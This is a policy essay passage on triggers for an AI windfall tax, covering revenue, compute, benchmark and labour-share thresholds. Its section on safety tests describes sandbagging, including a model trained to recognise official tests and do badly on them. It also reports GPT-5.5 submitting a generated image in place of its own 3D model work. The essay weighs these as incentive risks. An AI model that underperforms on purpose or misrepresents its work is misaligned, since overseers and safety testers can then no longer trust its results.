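So the Casar bill seems to have no financial trigger. Unemployment plays a part, but only in setting the rate. The bill uses a measure called U-4, which adds to the unemployed those who have given up looking because they believe there is no work for them. While U-4 is 5% or lower, a company owes the larger of two amounts:

- 2% of the market value of the tokens its models process.
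- 3% of what it receives for AI services, plus certain transactions with related companies.

Both rates rise with unemployment. The first amount is larger only when the tokens are worth more than 1.5 times what the company receives for them. If a developer sells $10 billion of tokens at their market value, it owes $300 million under the second calculation. If it gives most of its service away, processing tokens worth $5 billion but taking in $1 billion, it owes $100 million under the first calculation.

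Casar told the New York Times, in an interview excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *The AI Token Tax*, that the rule would stop companies from gaming the tax by redefining a token. But if the tax depends on value, as PRIA describes it, a new definition should make little difference. A company that split each token in two would have twice as many, each worth half as much. The rule seems more useful against bundling. A search company that charges nothing for AI answers would still owe tax on the tokens used to write them.

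Someone would still have to price those tokens. Casar argued in The American Prospect that AI companies already track usage because they bill their largest customers for it. If a company also sells the same model to outsiders, the tax authority can look at its price list, but a company that used a model only in its own products would have none. Before the bill existed, Douglas Holtz-Eakin of the American Action Forum raised a more basic doubt, asking Bloomberg Government how anyone would "identify one token" when software can divide and rearrange data endlessly.

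Open-weight models present another problem because anyone can download and run them without buying anything from the developer. In that case, the bill would tax the company that runs the model if it does so to reduce workforce costs. The tax authority would then have to establish why the company installed the software, which is much harder than establishing what it paid.

Senator Kelly's Make AI Work for Americans Act, introduced in September, would tax digital advertising revenue, AI use and AI companies' "excess profits" (Roll Call, *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’*, 2026). For the tax on use, the bill defines a unit of processing as 10 kilobytes of data, which the tax columnist Leahey (2026) considers an odd choice. Kilobytes are easy to count but have little to do with anyone's gains. A 100,000-word novel takes up about 600 kilobytes as plain text, or 60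 units, while a short 6-megabyte video clip is 600 units. A careful legal analysis might fit into one unit and be worth far more than either.

### Companies that stay just below a threshold

When a rule applies only to companies above a certain size, economists look for "bunching", an unusually large number of companies just below the threshold. They fit a smooth curve to the numbers of companies at sizes further from the threshold, use it to estimate how many companies would be near the threshold without the rule, and compare that estimate with the actual count.

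*Under the Radar* (Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez 2018) examines how companies in Spain respond to a revenue threshold. A special unit of the Spanish tax agency monitors companies with annual revenue above €6 million more closely than others. Tax rates do not jump at that point, so avoiding scrutiny is the main reason to stay below it. Company accounts from 1999 to 2007 show clear bunching just under €6 million. The bunching was stronger in industries where transactions leave a longer paper trail, presumably because close monitoring is a greater threat to a company when inspectors have more records to check.

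In France, many labour rules begin at 50 employees, including a duty to set up a works council. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) reports that 416 French manufacturing firms had exactly 49 employees in 2000, while only 160 had 50. Garicano and colleagues fitted a model in which better managers run larger firms to data from 1995 to 2007. They estimated that, to produce this pattern, the rules must cost firms the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on labour. They put the loss to the economy at 3.4% of GDP if wages cannot easily fall, and 1.3% if they can.

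Some of the French firms may have misreported their size without changing it. Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022) compared different official records for the same firms and found much less bunching in payroll data than in tax returns. If so, the loss to the economy would be smaller than Garicano and colleagues estimated, but the threshold would still have made firms' tax returns less accurate.

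These findings apply only partly to leading AI developers, which grow much faster. A company that grows by 5% a year takes more than two years to get from 10% below a threshold to the threshold. Anthropic said in September 2025 that its annualised revenue had risen from about $1 billion to over $5 billion in eight months. At that pace, a company covers the same distance in about 16 days. To stay below the threshold, it would have to give up most of its future sales, not just a few per cent.

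Companies have a much stronger incentive to stay below the threshold under the Sanders bill than under the Spanish or French rules, because a company that crosses it loses half of its shares. A developer whose revenue triples every year would probably still cross it, but a robotics manufacturer with receipts of $190 million and growth of 5% might well stop growing, because it would take many years to earn back what it lost. With a threshold as low as $200 million, bunching is likely to be most common among ordinary suppliers, who are the least likely to be earning a windfall.

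Large developers would have more to gain from splitting up. If company C from the first example split into two companies with $10 billion of receipts each, neither would owe the 5% levy. The Sanders bill prevents the simplest version of this with an aggregation rule from the existing tax code, which generally treats companies as one when the same owners control more than half of each. Two developers with a common 40% shareholder would still count as separate, as would a developer and an independent company that sold the developer's model under licence.

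The bill also requires any business that spends more than a certain amount in a year on AI services, data centres, computing equipment or advanced robotics to tell the tax authority how much it bought and from whom. The threshold is the one existing law uses to define a small business, currently a little over $30 million. These reports would make it difficult for a developer to hide a few very large customers. They would reveal little about the revenue of a chatbot company with millions of customers paying $20 a month, though payment processors would have records of those sales.

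A tax threshold gives companies a reason to split up, while a receipts tax, which applies at every stage of production, gives them a reason to merge with their suppliers. Aggregation rules address only the first incentive.

### Taxes on revenue in Spain and Britain

Spain imposed two temporary levies in December 2022, when energy prices and interest rates were high. Large energy companies had to pay 1.2% of their Spanish sales, and large banks 4.8% of their net interest income and fees. Both applied in 2023 and 2024, and the law forbade companies to pass the cost on to customers.

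The trigger was unusually hard to manipulate because it used 2019 revenue, which companies could no longer change in 2022. A bank was liable only if its interest and fee income had reached €800 million in 2019, and energy companies with sales below €1 billion that year were exempt. An AI tax could not easily copy this, because 2023 accounts would miss most of the industry's growth and any company founded since.

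Both levies were, loosely speaking, taxes on revenue, but the bank levy came closer to taxing a windfall. It applied to net interest income, which is what a bank earns on loans minus what it pays to depositors. That amount already excludes the bank's largest cost, and it rises when interest rates do. The energy levy applied to sales. A fuel company with sales of €20 billion owed €240 million, which would be 60% of its profit at a 2% margin and 6% at a 20% margin.

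In January 2025, Spain's parliament rejected a decree to extend the energy levy, so the levy lapsed. A new tax replaced the bank levy for 2024 to 2026, with rates that rise from 1% to 7% as a bank's net interest income and fees increase. The new tax therefore has kinks, or points where the marginal rate rises, while the old bank levy had a single rate.

In November 2025, the British government announced another kind of revenue tax, the Oil and Gas Price Mechanism. It was meant to replace the existing levy on North Sea profits, which was due to end by March 2030. It would charge 35% on revenue from the part of the price above a threshold, initially $90 for a barrel of oil and 90 pence for a therm of gas. A producer selling oil at $110 a barrel would owe 35% of $20, or $7 a barrel, while one selling at $85 would owe nothing, however much it sold.

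This design largely avoids the usual objection to taxing revenue. A barrel costs about the same to produce whether it sells for $85 or $110, so the extra $25 is nearly all profit, and the government can measure it without examining the company's costs. This works because oil has a world price and the windfall comes from a rise in that price.

AI windfalls would probably come from higher sales and lower costs rather than higher prices. The price of a given level of AI performance has fallen steeply for years, and developers have grown by selling far more of it. A company could become enormously profitable while cutting its prices, as long as its costs fell faster, and a tax triggered by rising prices would not apply to those profits. A price trigger might work for computing power if a shortage of chips doubled the rent of a data centre, but then the owners of the chips would pay the tax, and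 AI developers would be among the customers paying the higher rents.

### Indexing, averaging and phasing in

A threshold fixed in dollars falls every year in real terms. With inflation at 3%, the Sanders bill's $200 million threshold would be worth about $149 million in today's money after ten years. The bill's reporting rule avoids this problem because it borrows a small-business limit that rises with inflation. Britain also planned to raise its oil and gas thresholds in line with consumer prices.

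Inflation matters little in an industry where receipts can multiply within a year. A legislature that wants to tax only the few largest companies could tie the threshold to the size of the AI industry, for example by covering any company with more than 5% of all AI receipts. At most 19 companies could then be liable. But a company might cross the threshold because a rival's receipts had fallen, and every company's liability would depend on figures that only the tax authority could see.

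Averaging revenue or profit over several years reduces the effect of one unusual year. Since 2023 the United States has applied a 15% minimum tax to companies whose reported profits average more than $1 billion over three years. Suppose a windfall tax applies to profit above $15 billion a year. One company earns nothing for two years and then $45 billion, while another earns $15 billion every year. A yearly test taxes $30 billion of the first company's profit and none of the second's, although both earned the same total. A three-year average taxes neither. Averaging also leaves companies with much less to gain from moving a sale from December to January.

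The drawback of averaging is that it delays the tax, and the delay increases with the speed of growth. If a developer's receipts in successive years are $40 million, $120 million, $360 million and $1.08 billion, it crosses a yearly threshold of $200 million in the third year. Its average for the first three years is $173 million, so it crosses a threshold based on the three-year average a year later, when its receipts are three times as large. An average of profits also counts past losses, which is fair to investors who waited for a profit but delays the tax further.

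Phasing in a tax removes the jump in tax at a threshold, but it can produce very high marginal rates during the phase-in. Suppose a 25% profits tax applies in full to companies with receipts of $20 billion, and the rate rises steadily from zero as receipts go from $10 billion to $20 billion. A company with a constant profit margin of 20% would face a marginal rate of 75% on its profit just before it reached $20 billion, because each extra sale would add taxable profit and also raise the rate on all its other profit. If the phase-in ended at $50 billion instead, the highest marginal rate would still be about 56%.

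The Wyden staff paper proposes phasing in its tax according to the age of equipment. Most operators would pay only on the share of their data centre assets put into service after 2023, so a centre with $1 million of older equipment and $4 million of newer equipment would pay 20% less tax. The tax would then grow as the operator replaced its machines. This would protect people who invested before they could have known about the tax, though it would also give operators a mild reason to keep old servers running.

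A simpler way to combine a receipts trigger with a profits tax would be to exempt the first $5 billion of profit and require companies to file a return once their receipts exceeded $5 billion. Profit from sales cannot exceed sales, so no company would owe tax at the moment it crossed the receipts threshold. At a rate of 25%, companies A and B from the first example would file returns and pay nothing, and company C would owe $1.75 billion.

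## Capability as a trigger

A capability trigger bases tax liability on what a company's AI systems can do. It might therefore identify a company that has just built an extraordinary system but not yet sold it, whereas a trigger based on revenue or profit would not. The law could measure capability directly with tests or use training compute as a proxy, as the Sanders bill does.

One argument for a capability trigger is that it can apply before a model earns much revenue. A developer can use a new model internally for months before releasing it, and customers then need time to reorganise their work around it. A tax authority that began collecting information during this period would get some practice before large sums were at stake. The company would also have less money to lobby against the tax than it would later.

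Capability is also closer than profit to the cause of the disruption people fear, so it may be a good sign of how much help they will need. Suppose AI takes over work for which employers used to pay $100 billion a year in wages, and competition between developers pushes the price of that work down to $5 billion. A profit trigger might never go off, even though workers have lost $100 billion a year. A capability trigger would go off, but the developers would have almost no windfall to tax, because most of the gain would have gone to employers and their customers.

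### Counting the operations used in training

Legislators who want to single out advanced AI have mostly used training compute. A common rule of thumb for language models is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the number of operations, N the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D the number of tokens in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of data takes about 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the 10^25 line in the Sanders bill. With 20 trillion tokens it takes 1.2 × 10^25, which is over the line.

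If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, 10^25 operations cost about $14 million, which is a small sum for a leading developer.

California sets a higher threshold, for safety regulation rather than tax. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a "frontier developer" is one that trains a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A "large frontier developer" is one that, with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. All frontier developers must publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about serious safety incidents, but only large ones must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

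SB 53 counts fine-tuning and other later training toward its compute threshold, as well as the original training run. A developer that trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and then adds 3 × 10^25 of further training exceeds the threshold. The definition in the U.S. Senate bill does not mention later training, so a company could argue that only the original run counts.

Compute has advantages as a trigger because a developer can estimate it before training begins, and an inspector can compare the company's figure with bills for electricity and rented chips. SB 53 directs state officials reviewing its definitions to look for these qualities: developers should be able to work out early whether the law covers them, and outsiders should be able to check. A capability test cannot give a developer the same early notice, because nobody knows exactly what a model can do until it exists.

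But a fixed line drifts as training methods improve. If better methods divide the compute needed for a given level of ability by g each year, a model that needs C₀ operations today will need

C₀ ÷ g^t

after t years. Suppose g is 3. Ability that takes 10^25 operations today will take 3.3 × 10^24 next year and 3.7 × 10^23 in three years. A developer that stayed just under a fixed line of 10^25 could by then build a model that would take about 2.7 × 10^26 operations today, and it would owe nothing. Meanwhile cheaper chips would bring more companies over the line, including some whose models were nowhere near the best.

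The Senate bill and SB 53 both provide for yearly reviews, but the reviews would probably move their thresholds in opposite directions. The Senate bill's threshold would fall as methods improved, by an amount that depends heavily on the Treasury secretary's estimate of g. After three years, it would be 1.25 × 10^24 if g is 2 and 1.6 × 10^23 if g is 4, an eightfold difference.

California's Department of Technology must instead recommend, every year from 2027, how to keep the definition focused on frontier models. As the largest training runs grow, that should mean raising the threshold. This approach seems better suited to a windfall tax, because an ability that every competitor has rarely earns any of them an extraordinary profit. A threshold that falls every year covers more and more ordinary companies.

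The department can only advise the legislature. An earlier version of SB 53 let the attorney general make adjustments by regulation, but legislators removed that power to address opponents' concerns, according to a California State Assembly analysis. They also raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have let a state agency change the compute threshold starting in 2027.

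SB 1047 also had a cost test. According to the California State Assembly's analysis, training had to cost more than $100 million at the market price of computing. At $2 per chip-hour, a model trained with 10^26 operations would cost about $140 million, so the bill would cover it. At $1, the same model would cost $70 million and would not be covered. A cost test therefore adjusts to cheaper chips without officials having to decide anything, but it doesn't account for better methods.

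Training compute also leaves out the computing a model uses to perform a task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 stood out only at its high effort setting and did less well at medium and low effort, according to LeMagIT's *Claude Fable 5.2 est toujours plus performant…et encore très cher* (2026). The model's ability therefore varies with how much the user spends, even though its training compute stays the same.

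### Scores on paid work

A legislature could measure capability directly by giving AI systems jobs that people have been paid to do. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collects 240 such projects, most of them from freelancers. The projects include architectural drawings, animated advertisements and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

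An AI agent receives the client's brief and files and must produce the finished work. Trained human evaluators compare the result with the professional's version and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The main score, the automation rate, is the percentage of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's.

The best agent in October 2025 scored 2.5%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8% by July 2026, and in November Anthropic announced a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. A lawmaker writing a tax in 2025 to begin when AI could do a substantial share of paid work would have had to set the threshold without knowing how fast scores would rise.

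| Line chosen in October 2025 | Multiple of the best score at the time | When a model crossed it |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2 | By July 2026 |
| 10% | 4 | By July 2026 |
| 25% | 10 | By November 2026 |
| 50% | 20 | Not by early December 2026 |

In 2025, a 10% threshold on the test would have looked cautious, but a model crossed it in less time than many bills spend in committee. A 50% threshold now seems the most sensible of the four, though at the time it would have looked too high to ever trigger the tax. Probably no one could have known that in advance. A lawmaker could have guessed from the trend in other tests, but that guess would have determined whether the tax began in 2026 or years later.

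The law would also have to specify the test conditions. In the July round, each agent had up to 24 hours per project and access to more than 30 professional applications. A second AI agent criticised the work until it was satisfactory or the budget ran out. The budget was $50 per project for most models and $150 for Fable 5, which costs more to run. Part of the rise since 2025 therefore came from better tools and procedures, and a company that wanted a low score could ask to be tested with the old ones.

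The choice of judge matters even more. When the Center for AI Safety tried replacing its human evaluators with an AI judge, the score for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 rose from 6.3% to 17.9%. If the tax applied above 10%, OpenAI would have owed it only under the AI judge's score. In one project, GPT-5.5 had submitted a polished picture from an image generator instead of a view of its own crude 3D model, and a judge had to open the 3D file to notice.

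Even with human judges, the score has a margin of error. If the projects are a random sample of freelance work, the standard error of a score p on n projects is

√(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

A score of 41.3% on 240 projects has a standard error of about 3.2 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 35% to 48%. A company that scored just above a 40% threshold would therefore have a strong argument for a retest.

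新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese report on the results, explains that Fable 5's first published score of 16.1% covered only 218 of the 240 projects because American export controls had interrupted the testing. If Fable 5 had failed all 22 missing projects, its score would have been 14.6%. With a tax threshold of 15%, the company's liability could have depended on how the law treated those 22 projects, which were missing because of the same government that collected the tax.

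Whether a model triggers the tax can depend on which exam is used. On Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a test of 122 professional tasks, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 scored 43.4% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 42.6%. On the Remote Labor Index, both scored about 21%, according to Anthropic's November announcement. A 40% threshold would have triggered the tax for both models on the first exam and for neither on the second.

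Neither exam measures how much of the economy AI can take over. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect AI to become more useful in practice as scores on the Remote Labor Index and similar tests rise. But they note that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so a high score does not mean that AI can replace a whole profession. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on work from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee.

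Mazeika and colleagues also propose measuring "autoflation", the percentage by which AI lowers the total cost of the whole set of projects. This comes closer to economic effects than the automation rate does. Suppose three projects cost $200, $600 and $1,200 when people do them, and an AI agent can complete only the cheapest, for $20. The automation rate is 33%, but the total cost falls from $2,000 to $1,820, so autoflation is 9%. A tax meant to follow economic disruption should probably use autoflation, though a company could influence it by changing its prices.

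### The contract that depended on artificial general intelligence

Instead of using a score, the law could rely on a panel of experts to declare that AI had reached a certain level. For years, a contract between Microsoft and OpenAI depended on a similar declaration. Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI's charter defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

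*Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the changes in this arrangement from 2019. The charter's definition of AGI was too vague to determine who owned what. In December 2024 The Information, a technology news outlet, reported that a 2023 agreement had made the definition more concrete by specifying that OpenAI would reach AGI only when it had developed systems that could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total.

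Microsoft's planning documents from early 2023 set a target of $92 billion for the return on its early investments, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026). The similarity suggests that the companies were defining AGI partly as the point at which investors had received their promised return. The clause had come to depend largely on money rather than machine ability, but it was still not a simple profit test, because somebody would have had to judge whether a system could generate profits it had not yet earned.

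In October 2025, OpenAI announced that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI it made (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI would continue sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods would end then or in 2030, whichever came first. But Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products until 2032 whatever the panel decided, so the companies had already reduced how much depended on its decision.

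The arrangement lasted six months. In April 2026 Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI's payments would run through 2030, "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress", at the same percentage but with a cap on the total. Quartz (2026) reports a rate of 20%, citing a source who spoke to CNBC. Microsoft's licence still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. Willison concludes that the AGI clause no longer applies, and the panel apparently never ruled.

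These two companies know OpenAI's systems better than almost any other organisation, and they replaced a judgement about capability with a date and a sum of money. That counts against using declarations as a trigger, although the companies were also bargaining over other terms. OpenAI, for example, won the freedom to sell its products through any cloud provider.

A tax would need a different procedure. OpenAI stood to gain from declaring AGI, so the panel's job was to stop it from doing so too early. A company that would owe tax after a declaration would have no reason to make one, so the panel would need the power to open a case itself and to examine models the company had not released. If nine experts split five to four over a tax worth $3 billion a year, the company would almost certainly challenge the decision in court.

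### Waiting for the economy to change

The law could base the trigger on the models' effects instead of the models themselves. Anthropic's framework and Casar's bill both respond to unemployment, but AI might lower pay without putting many people out of work. Labour's share of income, the percentage of national income that workers receive as pay and benefits, would reflect this.

Suppose national income is $100 and workers receive $60. AI then raises income to $120, but pay rises only to $63. Labour's share has fallen from 60% to 52.5%, even though workers earn 5% more than before. A tax triggered when labour's share falls below 55% would now take effect. The timing would be about right if the tax is meant to replace revenue from taxes on wages, which now apply to a smaller part of the economy, but there would be no good reason to trigger it if the aim is to rescue workers from poverty.

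A trigger based on a national statistic has a large advantage over the others because no company can do much to influence it. Holding back one model would hardly change the statistic, and the trigger does not depend on how a company tests its systems.

But labour's share can fall for many reasons. In the United States it fell by several percentage points in the decade after 2000, long before current AI. Statisticians also revise their figures. If the threshold is 55%, and a first estimate of 54.8% is later revised to 55.3%, companies will have paid a tax they did not owe. A three-year average would help, but it would delay the trigger further, and the main reason for using capability was that it might provide an early trigger. The law would also need a separate rule for which companies pay, because a national statistic does not identify them.

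### When a safety test decides a tax bill

It would probably be a mistake to base a windfall tax on the tests that developers and governments already run for dangerous abilities such as hacking, even though the testers have the necessary access and expertise.

Consider a developer deciding whether to run a test that no law requires. It gains if

V > c + p × T

where V is what the information is worth to the company, c is the cost of the test, p is the chance that the model scores above the tax line, and T is the tax it would then owe. Without the tax, a $10 million test is worth running if the information is worth more than $10 million. If there is a 20% chance of a $3 billion tax bill, the information has to be worth more than $610 million. Many useful safety tests would fail that condition.

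Even when the law requires a test, a company can deliberately score low, which researchers call sandbagging. It can also lower its score less blatantly by choosing a lower effort setting, a smaller budget or no critic, and describing each choice as a way to save money. Today, however, developers want high scores on tests of useful work because they attract customers.

Safety rules also rely on companies' honesty. SB 53 requires large developers to set their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, assess their models against them and publish summaries of the results. It forbids materially false statements, except those made in good faith. The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation may be enough when a company has little to lose by being honest, but it would be trivial beside a $3 billion tax bill. A company that found no dangerous capabilities because its testing was cursory might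 still qualify for the good-faith exception.

The government's incentives would also get worse. If a high score makes a company liable for the windfall tax but leads the safety agency to hold back its model, the Treasury may lose more revenue from delayed profits than it gains from the tax. The Treasury would collect the most if the model were found capable enough to tax and safe enough to sell, so officials might feel some pressure to reach that finding. A president in a dispute with a company could also threaten to have its model retested.

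The State of AI argues against public stakes in AI companies on the principle "never let the verifier hold a position in the outcome being verified". A government that tests a model and collects a tax when the model scores well breaks that rule almost as clearly as one that owns shares. The argument therefore also applies to a capability-triggered tax, one of the taxes the essay prefers, unless someone other than the government does the testing.

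A compute trigger avoids most of these problems because nobody has to examine the finished model, but it does have a smaller version of them. If a tax used the same definition as SB 53, a company that understated its compute to reduce its tax would also have to understate it to the safety authorities, or risk the tax and safety authorities comparing its reports.

### Separate tests, outside auditors and a profit base

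A defender of capability triggers could answer that tax and safety need different tests. The tax authority would test whether a model can design a bathroom, and the safety agency would test whether it can break into a computer network. A poor result on the bathroom test would then not mislead the safety agency about the model's ability to hack.

This helps, but methods that lower one score tend to lower others too. The worst case would be if a company trained a model to recognise official tests and do badly on them. Safety testers could not then trust any of the model's results, even though the company had only wanted to save tax.

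The need to attract customers partly limits how far a company can understate its model's capability. A company that advertises a model as able to complete 40% of freelance projects cannot easily tell the tax authority that the figure is 15%. This check does not apply to a model that the company uses only internally, which is where a capability trigger was supposed to have an advantage over a revenue trigger.

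Outside auditors could choose the settings themselves, and the tests would be affordable. At $150 per project, the computing for all 240 projects in the Remote Labor Index costs at most $36,000, plus the evaluators' pay. Finding independent auditors would be harder. Scale AI, which runs the human evaluations for the index, sold 49% of itself to Meta in 2025. That stake may not matter much for a research benchmark, but it would be unacceptable in an auditor whose findings decided how much tax Meta's competitors paid. Auditors would also need access to unreleased models and enough skill to notice when a company had weakened one.

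The third reply is to use capability only to determine which companies are covered, and profit to determine how much they owe. An unprofitable company would then owe nothing that year even if it scored high, but a company with $13 billion of profit, under a 25% tax on profit above $5 billion, would still save $2 billion by scoring just below the threshold. Basing the tax on profit therefore does much more to keep test results reliable at young companies than at rich ones.

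If the threshold were low enough that every leading developer had passed it years ago, and coverage were permanent, no new safety test could change anyone's tax. A compute threshold of 10^25 operations would do this reasonably well. The drawback is that the trigger would only define which companies count as AI companies, and would no longer provide warning of a new and more disruptive kind of AI.

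### "Both" and "either"

A legislature could combine capability with a financial trigger. Suppose the thresholds are a score of 30% on an independent test of paid work and $10 billion in annual receipts, and a liable company owes 25% of its profit above $5 billion. Of three invented companies, Heron has an excellent model but few customers, Kestrel sells excellent models on a large scale, and Wren earns a great deal from older, cheaper models.

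| Company | Test score | Receipts | Profit | Tax if both lines are required | Tax if either is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heron | 45% | $2 billion | −$6 billion | Nothing | Nothing |
| Kestrel | 40% | $40 billion | $13 billion | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| Wren | 12% | $60 billion | $20 billion | Nothing | $3.75 billion |

The "both" rule raises $2 billion but doesn't tax Wren, which has the largest profit. It also gives Kestrel a reason to score low, since a result of 29% would save it the whole $2 billion. Under the "either" rule, Kestrel owes the same whatever it scores, because its receipts already make it liable. The "either" rule therefore does much less to discourage honest testing at the companies whose models the most people use.

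SB 53 sensibly reserves its heaviest duties for companies that exceed both a compute threshold and a revenue threshold, because paperwork is a burden even for a company that is losing money. A tax on profit already does not apply to companies that are losing money, so it does not need a second condition to protect them.

Under the "either" rule, though, the capability trigger has very little effect on the tax owed. Heron is liable but owes nothing because its first $5 billion of profit is exempt. By the time its profit exceeds that, its receipts will probably have passed $10 billion, which would make it liable anyway. If the receipts threshold were also $5 billion, the test score could never change what a company owed on profit from sales.

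A capability trigger matters only when a company can owe tax without making a profit. A 5% levy on all receipts would cost Heron $100 million on top of its $6 billion loss. A tax like Sanders's would take half of Heron's shares, giving it more reason than either of the other companies to make its highly capable model appear ordinary.

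## What a windfall tax does to investment and how much it raises

A tax on economic rent alone should not deter investment, even at a very high rate. The economists Korinek and Lockwood (2026) conclude that governments could in principle tax AI rents at close to 100% without distorting investment. A 90% tax on rent would have left the translation company's investors with $2.4 million in their good year, more than twice the $1 million they needed.

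A tax authority can observe a company's profit but not how much of it is rent. Large profits appear only at companies that succeeded, and part of them compensates investors for risking money on ventures that usually fail. Korinek and Lockwood therefore distinguish returns that investors expected to be excessive from returns that look excessive only in hindsight.

A hypothetical AI venture costs $1 billion. It has a 5% chance of returning $40 billion and otherwise returns nothing. The average return is $2 billion, so the expected profit is $1 billion. A windfall tax is then introduced that takes 50% of any venture's lifetime profit above $10 billion. If the venture succeeds, it makes a profit of $39 billion, of which $29 billion is above the threshold, so it owes $14.5 billion. The expected tax is 5% of that, or $725 million, and the expected profit falls to $275 million.

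The tax takes 37% of a successful venture's profit but 72.5% of the profit investors expected when they put in their money, because the 19 ventures in 20 that fail get nothing back. Investors who want an expected profit of at least $200 million would still go ahead, but those who want $500 million would not, and the state would then collect nothing. At a tax rate above about 69%, the venture would lose money on average.

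A higher threshold would help. A successful venture needs $19 billion of profit to make up for 19 failures, so a tax on profit above $19 billion would take only rent (leaving aside what the investors could have earned elsewhere). At a 50% rate, it would take $10 billion from a success, which would halve the expected profit. But the right threshold depends on the odds of success, and would be $1 billion for a venture with an even chance and $99 billion for one with a 1% chance. No official knows those odds for a new AI company.

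The same tax also favours large companies. If a company runs 20 of these ventures and only one succeeds, it spends $20 billion, receives $40 billion and owes $5 billion. A start-up that ran only the successful venture would owe $14.5 billion.

### Sharing the losses

A state can avoid discouraging such ventures by bearing the same share of their costs as it takes of their gains. The Brown tax, which the economist E. Cary Brown described in 1948, does this immediately and in cash. At a 50% rate, the state pays half of every dollar investors spend and takes half of every dollar that comes back. Investors in the AI venture then put in $500 million for a 5% chance of $20 billion, which is worth $1 billion on average. They expect to double their money, as they would without a tax.

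This is full loss offset. The government would in effect buy half of every AI project at cost, whereas the Sanders bill would take half of each company without paying for it. The policy would be hard to sell to voters, because a developer that spent $30 billion more than it took in would receive $15 billion from the government. Companies would also have a reason to exaggerate their costs.

In 1975, the economists Ross Garnaut and Anthony Clunies Ross proposed a tax on mines and oil fields that has some of the same advantages but requires no payments from the state. Under their resource rent tax, a company carries its losses forward, and the tax authority adds interest to them every year at a set rate. The company starts to pay only after its income has cleared the whole balance, which means that the project has earned the set return. The balance in year t is

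A_t = (1 + k) × A_(t−1) + R_t − C_t

where k is the set return, R is revenue and C is spending, including spending on equipment. If the balance is positive, the company pays the tax rate times the balance, which then returns to zero.

A mine that costs $10 billion, for example, might bring in $4 billion, $6 billion and $8 billion after running costs in its first three years. With a set return of 15%, the balance is −$7.5 billion after the first year, −$2.6 billion after the second and $5 billion after the third. At a tax rate of 50%, the company owes $2.5 billion in the third year and half of its net income every year after that. Australia has taxed offshore petroleum in roughly this way since the 1980s. The Congressional Research Service's *Crude Oil Windfall Profits Taxes* lists a tax on profits above a legislated rate of return among the options for the United States.

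Interest on past losses doesn't help a project that never earns anything. For the AI venture with a 5% chance of success, the set return would have to be 1,900% to make up for the failures. This is less of a problem for oil companies because they drill many wells and can deduct the cost of dry wells from the income of productive ones.

A company that has only losses can benefit from merging with a profitable one that can use those losses to reduce its tax. Oil companies with large past losses have done this in Britain. The OBR's *Oil and gas revenues* (2025), a guide from the country's official budget forecaster, shows such mergers lowering tax receipts until 2028–29. A failed AI start-up might similarly find a buyer for its losses, which would return some money to its investors. But tax authorities often restrict such deals because they look like tax avoidance.

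### Before or after the gains appear

An unexpected tax cannot discourage investment that has already been made. If Congress took $14.5 billion from a successful AI venture without ever having mentioned a windfall tax, the venture would still exist. In Korinek and Lockwood's model, an unexpected one-time tax on existing capital does less harm than a permanent tax on the normal return to capital, the return investors need in order to invest.

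They still consider such a tax impractical, because it looks like expropriation and because of time inconsistency. A government does best by promising not to tax a new industry and then breaking the promise once investors have spent their money, but investors can foresee this.

Suppose no windfall tax exists, but investors in the AI venture see a 50% chance that a future government will take 80% of any profit above $10 billion. The expected tax if the venture succeeds is $11.6 billion, which lowers the venture's expected profit from $1 billion to $420 million. If Congress instead passed a 30% tax today, and investors trusted the rate to last, they would expect a profit of $565 million. A modest tax announced in advance can therefore discourage investment less than the possibility of a severe tax later.

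This is a good argument for legislating before anyone has an AI windfall. It is weaker if investors expect a later Congress to raise the rate anyway.

### Four windfall taxes and what they raised

Governments have tried taxes of both kinds, and the yields have been very uneven.

| Tax | What it took | Expected revenue | Actual revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| US crude oil tax, 1980–1988 | Up to 70% of the price above a base price | $393 billion by 1990 | $80 billion |
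| UK utilities tax, 1997 | 23% of the amount by which a company's calculated value exceeded its sale price | £5.2 billion | About £5.2 billion |
| UK Energy Profits Levy, from 2022 | 25% of profit at first, now 38% | £8.5 billion from 2025–26 to 2030–31 | Over £11 billion by December 2025 |
| EU solidarity contribution, 2022 | At least 33% of profit above 120% of the 2018–2021 average | About €25 billion | No single comparable total |

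The American tax began as a compromise. The federal government had controlled oil prices since 1971, and when President Carter decided to let them rise, Congress wanted part of the industry's gain. Despite its name, the windfall profit tax was an excise on each barrel:

T = r × (P − B)

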